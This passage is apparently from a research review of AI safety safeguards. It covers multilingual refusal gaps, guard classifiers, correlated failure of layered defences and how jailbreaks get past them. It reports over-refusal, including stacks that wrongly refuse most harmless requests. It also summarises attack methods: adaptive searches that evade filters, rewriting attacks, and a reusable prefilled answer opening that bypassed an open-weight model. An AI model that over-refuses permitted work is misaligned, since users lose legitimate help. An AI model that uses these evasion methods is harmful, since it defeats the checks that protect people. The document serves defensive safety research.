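Oppong and colleagues calculated the probability that a model would reply with one of a set of standard refusal phrases, and found an average of about 1%. They did not grade the models' answers for refusal or harm because they considered automatic graders unreliable in these languages. The 1% figure understates refusal, since a model can refuse in other words or in another language. They give no comparable figure for English requests.

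Native speakers also read the answers and found repetition, copied prompts and replies in the wrong language, such as French in response to Twi. Such answers are hard to interpret. In one case, Mistral replied in Swahili to a request for help selling stolen goods. The paper's main text says the model clearly understood the request and complied, but the note with the example says it had only a limited understanding.

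### How both results can hold

The two papers have two models and two languages in common.

| Model and language | Harmful requests refused (Aziz and colleagues) | English signal retained, literal translations (Oppong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Swahili | 38.6% | 27.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Amharic | 9.8% | −7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Swahili | 22.9% | −1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Amharic | 4.4% | −1.2% |

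The pairing with the strongest English signal also had the most refusals. Four cases measured on different requests are too few to establish a relationship, but they do not suggest that either group measured badly.

A weak signal can still sort requests because sorting depends on the spread of the scores within a language, while the retained share depends on the size of the English gap. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, and their averages are d apart, the chance that a random harmful request outscores a random harmless one is

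Φ(d / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose that the gap is 10 in English and 1 in another language. The retained share is then only 10%, but if σ in the second language is 0.5, the score still ranks the harmful request higher about 92% of the time.

This does not explain the negative values. If d is negative, harmful requests score lower than harmless ones on average, and the formula gives less than 50%. Oppong and colleagues report negative values for Qwen in Swahili and Amharic, but Aziz and colleagues found that their score sorted requests well above chance in both languages.

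The reference direction may account for some of this disagreement. Oppong and colleagues used English alone, while Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages and found that removing the pooled direction reduced refusal more than removing the English one in Qwen and Gemma. The safe text probably matters too. Oppong and colleagues took safe English prompts from one collection and safe African-language text from others, including a translation corpus for Twi, so the differences they measured may reflect subject and style as well as harm. Aziz and colleagues made a cleaner comparison between languages by translating the same requests into each one. But their harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, and the score could partly reflect that difference. Settling the matter would require applying both directions to the same requests and grading the answers, which nobody has yet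 done.

### Smaller gaps in stronger models

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller gap. It describes a test by government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested Mistral Large and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 in English, French, Mandarin, Cantonese, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. The full set had 699 prompts per language on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks.

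A language model graded the answers first. People who knew the language then checked them and overrode its grade where they disagreed. On average, 85.1% of one tested model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, but the report does not state which model got which score. Both tested models stayed within about 10 to 15% of their English results in every language.

Human annotators disagreed with the grading model on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Most often, the grading model had accepted a harmful answer because it began with a warning. Resistance to jailbreaks was the weakest category, with only about half of the answers acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Swahili for at least one model. English was not always the safest language. One model's privacy result in English was about 14% below its best result in another language.

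Aziz and colleagues found a larger gap, and the choice of languages explains much of the difference. The exercise included only one of their six low-resource languages, Swahili. The choice of models also matters. In Aziz and colleagues' tests, Gemma-2-9B, a smaller relative of one of the models in the exercise, refused 97.9% of harmful requests in English and 86.2% in Swahili. That gap of about 12 points falls within the exercise's range, so the two studies largely agree where they overlap.

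The exercise also measured whether answers were acceptable, while Aziz and colleagues measured whether models refused. An acceptable answer need not be a refusal, since some prompts were harmless and a model can respond safely to a harmful one by steering the user towards something legal. Annotators in the exercise could mark unusual cases as not applicable, whereas Aziz and colleagues counted garbled answers as failures to refuse. The exercise's results come from a single run with few annotators per language, and its Cantonese test left out the jailbreak prompts on which models did worst.

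*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on requests about local situations, written in ten African languages with English equivalents. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how well they handled the safety risk and for the quality of the language.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
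|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The safety gap nearly disappeared in the strongest model and was 44 points in the weakest of these four. The top score may be slightly too high, because the same company made the model and the grader. People reviewed a sample of the grades in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba and agreed with at least 87% of them.

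Safety and language ability fell together, which makes refusals harder to count. Azime and colleagues found many answers that gave no harmful help only because they were incoherent or incomplete. Counting these as refusals overestimates safety, while the rule used by Aziz and colleagues counts them as failures. Neither method shows that the model cannot yet write the language well.

An attacker cannot assume that translating a prompt into one of these languages will make a refusal less likely. While choosing a grader, the researchers tried Gemini 3.8 Flash, which blocked or failed to complete 36.3% of its judgements on unsafe African-language prompts but only 5.2% on unsafe English ones. However, it was grading answers rather than replying to users.

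### Guard classifiers in many languages

An operator might try to close the gap with a guard classifier trained on many languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware AI, describes two classifiers, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, trained on prompts in 46 languages. It gives their error rates by language group.

| Language group | Harmless prompts flagged, 0.8B | Harmful prompts missed, 0.8B | Harmless prompts flagged, 4B | Harmful prompts missed, 4B |
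|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| European languages and Hebrew | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |
| Average | 23.9% | 1.9% | 19.2% | 2.5% |

These classifiers miss few harmful prompts in any group, but the smaller one flags about two-thirds of the harmless prompts in the Indic and Southeast Asian groups. A service that blocked everything it flagged would be of little use to speakers of those languages. The report compares the groups with an English false positive rate of 4.3% from other benchmarks. Measured against the English rate in the same table, only the Indic and Southeast Asian rates are unusually high.

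The two rows may describe only two languages. The averages match an equal weighting of the 17 languages in PolyGuardPrompts, a multilingual test set that contains one Indic language, Hindi, and one Southeast Asian language, Thai. If the figures come from that set, they don't cover Tamil or Vietnamese. The table also has no row for African languages, although the training data included seven.

The report attributes the high false-positive rates in the Indic and Southeast Asian groups to a shortage of harmful training examples, but its figures do not support this. Harmful prompts made up 28.7% of the Indic training data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data. The shares were lower for the European, Arabic-script and East Asian groups, which had far fewer false positives.

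An earlier version of the classifier had failed for a clearer reason. The developers had translated only the harmful prompts, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin writing as a sign of danger. It confidently flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". Translating harmless prompts as well reduced the problem. Karne's retraining experiments pointed to the same remedy for indirect wording in English, with each style appearing in both harmful and harmless training prompts.

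For PolyGuard, *HaloGuard 1.0* gives only F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that are flagged). The 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard scored 87.1 on PolyGuardPrompts, between the two HaloGuard models at 86.1 and 88.0. Because F1 combines both kinds of error, these scores do not show whether PolyGuard has the same trouble with harmless prompts. The smaller HaloGuard's average of 86.1 looks respectable even though the classifier is close to unusable in two of the language groups.

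Existing guard classifiers do badly in African languages. In tests by Azime and colleagues, nearly half had an average F1 of 53.1% or less. About half of the test requests were harmful, so a classifier that gave every request the same label would score about 33% on the version of F1 they used. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful requests, while the others more often flagged harmless ones. General-purpose models did better. The best open one, which its developers had adapted to African languages, reached 90.6%.

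The researchers also trained their own classifier, with only 270 million parameters, and found it competitive with models up to 30 times larger. Its training and test requests described different situations but came from the same process, so the result may not hold for requests from real users.

### Wording that translation misses

Most of these tests began with English requests. A translated request keeps English assumptions about names, laws and what counts as harmful, and may not sound like anything a speaker of the language would write. In the joint exercise, the Canadian team evaluated the Cantonese answers for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was no longer harmful there. Vij and colleagues also found that models often avoided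 blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where these can seem impolite. Searching for direct refusal phrases would miss many of these answers.

Azime and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by starting from local situations. One concerns fake charity appeals for refugees in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, with a harmless request about how to register a charity there and a harmful one for help with the fraud. A language model wrote the situations and requests in English, and native speakers then checked that the situations were plausible and corrected the translations. Because the text was first written in English by a model, the collection captures local subjects better than local ways of speaking.

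Oppong and colleagues tested local wording more directly. Native speakers wrote two versions of each harmful request, a corrected literal translation and one phrased as people in their community would put it. Standard refusal phrases were only slightly less probable after the literal versions (1.05% on average) than after the local ones (1.15%), and the version that produced the stronger English signal varied by model and language. Because refusal phrases were so improbable after both versions, the test had little ability to detect an effect of local wording.

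The two versions also produced very similar activation differences, with cosine similarities between 0.95 and 0.996. Oppong and colleagues take this to mean that the models treated the versions as nearly the same in meaning. But they subtracted the same safe average from both, which raises the similarity regardless of what the requests mean.

Stronger evidence comes from IndoSafety, a benchmark in Indonesian and related languages that includes requests about local religious tensions, separatism and customs. Native speakers wrote or edited its requests. In the tests by Aziz and colleagues, the unmodified models refused few of the harmful ones. With the recalibrated classifier, the refusal rate rose from 6.0% to 68.1% for Qwen, from 14.9% to 88.7% for Gemma and from 16.2% to 60.4% for Llama.

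The classifier missed about 3% of the harmful requests on region-specific subjects, so local content did not prevent it from detecting the harm. Qwen still failed to refuse 39% of these requests after the classifier had flagged them, and Llama failed to refuse 50%. The low miss rate may have come with more false alarms, since the benchmark has no harmless requests and the researchers had to take them from another collection.

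Training on local examples can also make models safer without improving their cultural understanding. Azime and colleagues fine-tuned Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual model, on their requests and example answers. Its safety score in the African languages rose from 50.3 to 68.7, while its score for cultural understanding stayed at about 44. In a second model, adapted to African languages, safety rose from 50.5 to 73.9, but cultural understanding fell from 58.2 to 47.8.

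## Whether several safeguards fail together

Since refusal training and guard classifiers both have gaps, an operator may use several safeguards together, which safety engineers call defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of nuclear power plants, which need monitoring and emergency plans as well as reliable normal operation. An extra safeguard adds less protection the more often it fails on the same inputs as the others.

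### The chance that both fail

Suppose that two safeguards check the same harmful input and let it through with probabilities p1 and p2. Let B1 be 1 if safeguard 1 lets the input through and 0 if it blocks it, and define B2 in the same way for safeguard 2. The product B1B2 equals 1 only when both fail, so its average is the probability of a joint failure. The covariance of B1 and B2 is this average minus p1p2. Their correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(p1(1 − p1)) and √(p2(1 − p2)). Rearranging gives

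P(both fail) = p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

If the failures are independent, ρ is zero and the two probabilities multiply. Two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time then fail together 1% of the time. If ρ is 0.5, they fail together 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of the time. An input that gets past one then has a 55% chance of getting past the other, instead of 10%.

The difference grows when an attacker can try repeatedly.

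| Safeguards, each failing 10% of the time | Success in one attempt | At least one success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 88% |
| Two, correlation 0.5 | 5.5% | 68% |
| Two, independent | 1% | 18% |

These figures assume that both safeguards check the same input, that the probabilities and the correlation stay fixed, and that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. Real systems don't meet any of these assumptions exactly. Safeguards often run in sequence, and one that rewrites the prompt changes what the next one checks. Someone who sends an identical prompt 20 times may get the same verdict each time, so the extra attempts help less than the table suggests. Extra attempts help more if the person learns from each refusal. The operator may also close the account before the twentieth attempt.

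Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found numbers close to the invented ones. The study tested two language models as judges of actions proposed by AI agents, such as deleting a company's database, rather than of requests for harmful text. Each judge missed 10.5% of the 560 actions it should have blocked. The two judges missed the same 5.2% of actions, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was about 0.43.

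A set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text missed 13.4% of the same actions. The rules and one of the judges together missed 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected if they failed independently. But a safeguard can fail almost independently of another and still be easy to evade. Nobody adjusted the actions in Yang's collection to get past the safeguards, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a part of the collection covering subjects for which nobody had written rules.

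### Why separately built safeguards miss the same things

Engineers met this problem decades ago in software for safety-critical systems. Separate teams wrote several versions of the same program, hoping the versions would contain different faults. If two versions each fail once in a thousand uses and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million uses. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) reports that failures in experiments were strongly correlated, so the combined systems were much less reliable than independence would suggest, though still much more reliable on average than single versions.

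Littlewood and Strigini apply the mathematics of this research to systems that detect computer intrusions. Let θA(x) and θB(x) be the probabilities that detectors A and B miss a particular attack x, and let QA and QB be the averages of these probabilities over all the attacks that occur. If the detectors do not influence each other on any given attack, then

P(both miss) = QA × QB + cov(θA(x), θB(x))

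When the attacks that are hard for one detector are also hard for the other, the covariance is positive, so the detectors' failures are correlated.

As an invented example, suppose that 2 in every 11 harmful requests are well disguised, and that each of two filters misses 55% of the disguised requests and catches all the others. Each filter then misses 10% of requests overall, and 2/11 × 0.55 × 0.55 = 5.5% of requests get past both, the same as in the case with a correlation of 0.5. Neither filter affects the other, and different companies could have built them from different data. They fail together only because the same requests are hard for both to catch.

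The covariance can also be negative. If A misses 20% of one half of the attacks and B misses 20% of the other half, each misses 10% overall, but they never miss the same attack. Littlewood and Strigini call the deliberate search for such pairs "tailored diversity". It requires measuring each detector's performance on each type of attack, not just keeping development teams apart or making them use different methods. The two best detectors don't necessarily make the best pair.

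Some security experts object that probabilities do not apply to attackers, because attackers act deliberately. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the defender still does not know which attack will come next. This uncertainty justifies using the formula, but the formula's inputs can change. QA and QB are averages over the attacks that occur, and an attacker who finds a type of attack that both detectors miss will use it more often.

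### Seven safeguards around an older model

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested whether safeguards around language models fail together. They protected two open-weight models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, with seven safeguards and attacked them with 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark.

Four of the safeguards examine only the prompt. A likelihood filter blocks text to which the model assigns a very low probability, a token-anomaly statistic looks for odd surface features without using any model, and two probes classify the model's activations at an early and a middle layer. A guard classifier with 8 billion parameters checks both the prompt and the answer. A refusal-priming prompt is a standing instruction that makes the model more likely to refuse. The last safeguard, a perturbation aggregator, gives the model four randomly altered copies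 of the prompt, sorts the answers into refusals and non-refusals, and returns one from the larger group.

The main attack was an automated search that surrounded each request with ordinary sentences and adjusted which sentences it used to suit each safeguard. The researchers ran it three times with different random seeds. In a second attack, a language model rewrote the request based on the target's replies. For a typical request, the search tried 720 prompts and the rewriting attack tried only 24.

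| Safeguard on Vicuna-7B | Success of the search | Success of the rewriting attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% |
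| Guard classifier | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Five of the seven safeguards made no measurable difference to the search. The aggregator helped a little, and the guard classifier cut success from 74% to 3%. But it let through 19% under the rewriting attack, which had tried far fewer prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the classifier classified the added sentences as a jailbreak attempt but many of the rewritten requests as harmless.

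They note that the guard classifier still stopped 81% of the rewriting attempts. But 78% of these attempts failed even without a safeguard, so the classifier seems to have added little protection against this attack. The comparison may understate the classifier's protection if, as in the main attack, the search against it started from prompts that already worked on the model without safeguards.

The refusal-priming prompt, by contrast, was useless against the search but cut the rewriting attack's success rate from 22% to 7%. An operator who tested only one of these attacks would discard the safeguard that works against the other, so anyone who expects both attacks has a reason to use both safeguards.

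An automatic grader classified answers as harmful or not using the scoring instructions of Souly and colleagues. One of the two researchers also labelled 618 answers, most of them difficult to grade automatically, and judged more of them harmful than the automatic graders had. Using these labels would raise the success rates by at most six percentage points, far too little to affect the guard classifier's result under the search.

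### Three measures that are easy to confuse

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three things people may mean by saying that two safeguards fail together. Shared vulnerability means that an attacker can get the same harmful help past each safeguard, possibly with a different prompt for each. Joint failure, which the formula describes, means that one prompt gets past both. The third is the attacker's success rate against the assembled stack, with all the safeguards running. Two safeguards can have a high shared vulnerability even if no single prompt defeats both.

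To measure how often the safeguards fail on the same requests, the researchers compared which of the 100 requests succeeded against each safeguard. Some agreement would occur even without safeguards, because some requests are easier than others. They therefore ran the search repeatedly on the undefended Vicuna-7B, where the average correlation between pairs of runs was 0.620.

Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard classifier, the correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Five were above the 0.620 baseline, but by at most 0.026, well within the uncertainty. None of these pairs failed together measurably more than two runs of the same attack did with no safeguard present.

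The safeguards' failures were highly correlated, at 0.585 on average, but the experiment could not trace the correlation to similarities between particular safeguards. Most of it came from differences between the requests. When the researchers held constant how often the undefended model complied with each request, the average correlation fell to 0.171. That fits Littlewood and Strigini's explanation, in which varying difficulty alone produces correlated failure.

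The six pairs that included the guard classifier had much lower correlations, between 0.014 and 0.110. These look like evidence of complementary strengths, but correlation is misleading when one safeguard fails rarely and the other often. Yang gives the highest possible value for two failure rates p1 ≤ p2:

ρ_max = √(p1(1 − p2) / (p2(1 − p1)))

Given the failure rates of the guard classifier (3%) and the likelihood filter (72%), the highest possible correlation between their failures is about 0.11, and Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the same value. Nearly every request that got past the guard classifier must therefore have got past the likelihood filter too. The correlation is low only because the guard classifier seldom failed under this attack.

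To measure joint failure, the researchers tested every safeguard on 800 prompts collected from all the searches. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none, so their failures had a correlation of exactly 1. Any two safeguards that never block anything will agree perfectly, so this correlation gives no information about how they work. Two other safeguards blocked only 7 and 30 prompts, while the guard classifier blocked 786.

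A high blocking rate can also be misleading. On Llama-2-7B, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but its results still had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the undefended model. Most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway, just as the monitors mainly caught requests the model already refused. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend running the same prompts without any safeguard in every such test.

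The other comparisons were less informative on Llama-2-7B, because even without safeguards the search succeeded on only 15% of requests. The correlation between two undefended runs varied from 0.171 to 0.504, too widely to serve as a baseline. This kind of measurement works best when safeguards fail fairly often, so it is harder to apply to systems with stronger safeguards.

### The whole stack under attack

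An operator who has tested each safeguard separately might estimate their combined strength by counting the requests that got past every one. The researchers made this estimate for Vicuna-7B and then ran the search against all the safeguards together.

| Combination | Estimated success | Measured success | Success against its best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
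| Six, without the guard classifier | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly statistic and aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |

None of the four pairs of safeguards did better than its stronger member alone. The six safeguards without the guard classifier lowered attack success from 65% to 57%, so combining them had some value. But if the six failed independently, the combined success rate would be the product of their separate rates, about 14%. With all seven, the success rates are too close to zero to show whether the other six added anything to the guard classifier.

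Measured success was higher than the estimate in all five combinations without the guard classifier. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to safeguards interacting once they run together. The randomness of the search may explain much of it, however. Two runs against the undefended model each succeeded on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.620. By the formula, both runs succeed on

0.74² + 0.620 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 67%

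of them. Requiring success in two separate runs thus lowers the figure by seven percentage points when there is no safeguard to interact with. The gaps for the four pairs were between seven and nine points. Whatever the cause, an estimate pieced together from separate tests makes the stack look stronger than it is.

### How false refusals add up

Adding safeguards also gives a harmless request more chances to fail. If two safeguards wrongly refuse fractions f1 and f2 of harmless requests, and either can block a request, the total is

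f1 + f2 − P(both refuse)

The formula for joint failure also gives the last term, with f1 and f2 in place of p1 and p2. If each safeguard wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests, the total is 9.75% when their errors are independent and about 7.4% when the correlation is 0.5. Correlation lowers the total because the two safeguards wrongly refuse more of the same requests.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the seven safeguards on 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones. When the safeguards were tested separately, 60 of these requests were refused by at least one of them. If their errors had been independent, that number would have been about 81, so the safeguards made many of the same mistakes. But the combined stack refused 83 requests, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself.

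Unlike the gap in attack success, this gap cannot come from random search, because nobody was searching for harmless prompts and the result was the same in all three runs. The researchers attribute it to the two safeguards that change what the model generates. The refusal-priming prompt makes the model more likely to refuse, the aggregator gives it altered text, and together they cause refusals that neither causes alone.

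On Vicuna-7B, the guard classifier alone limited the search to a 3% success rate and refused 26% of the harmless requests. The full stack limited it to 2% but refused 83%. Against this attack, the other six safeguards produced no measurable gain in safety and made the system nearly useless for harmless requests of this kind.

The stack would refuse a smaller share of everyday requests, because the benchmark's 100 harmless requests were chosen for their closeness to harmful subjects. The researchers had set the thresholds of the filters and probes to block about 1% of a collection of general instructions, but at the same setting the middle-layer probe blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless requests. The stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless OR-Bench prompts, which sound risky too. Llama-2-7B with the full stack refused every harmless request in both sets, but it already refused half of the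 benchmark's harmless requests and 88% of the OR-Bench prompts without any safeguards.

### Better results from chosen combinations

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, report much better results from layered defences. They started with 19 attacks and 15 defences of three kinds: filters on the request, changes to the request such as an added safety reminder, and filters on the answer. They dropped the combinations that most damaged ordinary answers and tested the rest on Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5 against five of the more effective attacks. No single defence was best overall.

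They recommend three combinations for different needs and retested them on GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with 200 harmful requests, most of them new. The table gives relative reductions, so a fall in attack success from 50% to 5% counts as a 90% reduction.

| Combination | Attack success reduced by, older models | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Safe XSTest requests rejected, newer models | Added delay |
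|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two request filters, safety reminder, three answer filters | 97.4% | 100.0% | 96.3% | 7.6–8.0% | 2.2 seconds |
| Two request filters, two answer filters | 94.6% | 92.3% | 96.1% | 7.2–8.0% | 0.5 seconds |
| Two request filters, chosen for low memory use | 86.7% | 90.4% | 84.8% | 1.2% | None |

Without these defences, neither of the newer models rejected any of the safe XSTest requests. In tests on three other models, the combinations lowered a standard score for the quality of ordinary answers by 8% to 10%. The largest combination also needs filters totalling 43 billion parameters, several times the size of many of the models it might protect.

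The detailed results for Vicuna-7B show where the layers complemented one another. In one attack, the user hides the request among other material, and in another, a language model rewrites and disguises it. The attacker had up to 36 tries per request with the first and up to 80 with the second, and Luo and Han counted a request as a success if any try worked.

| Defences on Vicuna-7B | Success when hidden among other material | Success when rewritten and disguised |
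|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91% |
| Two request filters | 19% | 48% |
| Three answer filters | 53% | 4% |
| All five filters | 19% | 1% |
| Safety reminder only | 96% | 92% |
| All five filters and the reminder | 5% | 5% |

When a language model had rewritten the request, the answer filters caught nearly everything that the request filters missed, which is the complementary pattern Littlewood and Strigini recommend looking for. When the user had hidden the request among other material, adding the three answer filters to the two request filters made no difference. The filters therefore failed together under the second attack but not the first, so no single correlation describes both cases.

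Interactions between safeguards can also help. The safety reminder did almost nothing by itself, but adding it to the five filters cut the success rate of hidden requests from 19% to 5%. The rise from 1% to 5% for rewritten requests could be chance, since each figure comes from 100 requests.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The most important difference between the two studies is how the attackers behaved. Luo and Han chose attacks for their success on undefended models and used them unchanged, apart from repeated tries. They acknowledge that this method may miss attacks aimed at a particular defence. Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive attacks, adjusted to each safeguard or to the whole stack.

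Alotaibi and Ahmed also tried a fixed attack, adding the same computer-optimised text to every request. Readers can therefore compare fixed and adaptive attacks on the same model with the same safeguards.

| Safeguard on Vicuna-7B | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 74% |
| Likelihood filter | 0% | 72% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 5% | 65% |
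| Refusal-priming prompt | 13% | 75% |
| Guard classifier | 0% | 3% |

The likelihood filter blocked every prompt in the fixed attack because the added text looked like gibberish, but it blocked none of the prompts from the search, which were ordinary sentences. Testing with only the fixed attack would have made three safeguards look effective, even though they did little or nothing against the search.

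Adaptation explains only part of the difference between the studies. Luo and Han also selected defences that worked, while four of the seven in the other study rarely acted on the search's prompts. The two studies largely agree that guard classifiers provide most of the protection. The guard classifier withstood the adaptive search well, and the combinations that Luo and Han recommend consist mostly of guard classifiers.

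The false refusal rates also differ for other reasons. Luo and Han had already dropped the combinations that did most harm to ordinary answers, their newer models answered all the safe requests when undefended, and XSTest is a different set of questions. Their 8% is therefore not directly comparable with the other study's 83%. Neither study tested the recommended combinations against an adaptive attack. Luo and Han also left out the strongest commercial models, partly because their attacks hardly ever succeeded on them in preliminary tests.

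Tests of other defences suggest that an adaptive attack would do better than the fixed ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that a model processes for its user. They looked for successful attacks using several kinds of automated search and a competition with more than 500 participants. Most of the papers that proposed these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

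One of these defences was a model trained on examples of known attacks. Attacks on it succeeded 2% of the time in a fixed test and 96% of the time with an adaptive search. Of four separate filters, three let through more than 90% of the attacks and the fourth let through 71%. In the competition, people got past the defences in every scenario, including some in which the automated search failed.

These rates describe a determined attacker with a lot of computing power. In the filter tests, the search received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a chat service would not normally show its users. When hundreds of competitors succeed as a group, a typical competitor may still fail. Nasr and colleagues chose strong attackers because they wanted to know whether someone could break a defence, not how much effort it would take.

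They tested most of the defences one at a time, so their figures do not measure a layered defence. They report that their attacks still got through when they combined several filters, and they conclude that adding more filters does not solve the underlying problem. They still consider filters useful, because filters are easy to add and stop less skilled attackers. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, defeated a whole pipeline of safeguards by breaking its stages one after another.

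### What another layer buys

Correlated failure reduces the benefit of an extra safeguard but does not remove it. If safeguard 1 is already in place, adding safeguard 2 lowers the attack success rate by

p1 × (1 − P(2 fails given that 1 has failed))

Adding a second safeguard reduces the share of attacks that succeed whenever it blocks anything the first lets through. If each safeguard fails against 10% of attacks, the reduction is nine percentage points when the failures are independent and 4.5 points when their correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, an attacker needs about 18 attempts on average, compared with 10 against a single safeguard and 100 against two independent ones. Eight more attempts may discourage a curious user, but they will not delay an automated program for long unless the operator also notices and limits repeated attempts.

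The formula also explains why a safeguard's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to whether to add it. Yang extended the fixed rules with a set for cloud computing, which lowered the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the extra rules caught nothing that three language-model judges had all missed, so they added nothing to a system that already had the judges.

The original rules were more useful. For each group of three of the four judges, Yang counted how many of the actions the group missed would be caught by the rules, and how many by the fourth judge. Added up over the four groups, the rules caught 86 and the fourth judge 22. This supports combining safeguards that work in different ways, but the advantage depends on what happens when a judge refers a case to a person. Those figures count a referral as a miss. When Yang counted it as a catch, the rules added 31 and the fourth judge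 21.

Further layers of the same kind tend to add less protection. In Luo and Han's tests on Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5, WildGuard alone reduced attack success by 79.9%. Adding a second request filter raised the reduction to 86.7%, a third to 94.2% and a fourth to 95.4%. The score for ordinary answers fell by 9.6% with one filter and only 11.5% with all four, which suggests that the filters wrongly blocked many of the same requests.

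For two safeguards with the same failure rate p and the same false refusal rate f, the benefit and cost of adding the second have the same form:

fall in attack success = p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

rise in false refusals = f(1 − f)(1 − r)

Here ρ is the correlation between the safeguards' failures on harmful requests, and r is the correlation between their false refusals. If the two are equal, a strong correlation reduces the protection an added safeguard provides and the new false refusals it causes by the same proportion. It does not reduce the added delay and computing costs in this way.

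Suppose that a service receives a million harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones a day, that p is 10% and f is 1%, and that both correlations are 0.5. The second safeguard then stops 45 more harmful answers a day and refuses about 4,950 more harmless requests, or 110 for each harmful answer it stops. That many refusals may be acceptable if the harmful requests concern weapons, but may not be if they concern spoof news stories.

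Making each filter less strict avoids the extra false refusals but reduces protection, as Karne found when pairing monitors. The worst case is two filters that miss the same harmful requests but refuse different harmless ones. Testing each filter separately can miss this problem, as it missed 23 of the 83 false refusals in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack.

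## Safeguards in released models

The safeguards an attacker has to get past depend largely on how the developer released the model. An open-weight model has only its refusal training and any gaps the developer left in its knowledge. A hosted service may also use guard classifiers, monitor users and close their accounts.

### Open-weight models that depend on refusal

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters, and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to publish the parameters by 4 November. On 9 November, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. They had asked the model for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. It complied with 0.3% of direct requests, but when they supplied the opening of its answer,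 it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. The method worked for every kind of threat they tested.

The researchers used the same short text for every request, so an attacker who finds such a text can reuse it without further work. The text was a few lines long, so this attack is similar to the single-token cases but uses a longer input. The 99.4% is the highest figure they report, not an average, and neither percentage measures how much an answer would help someone carry out an attack. But the gap between the two would be expected if training had made compliant openings rare and left the model likely to continue from one.

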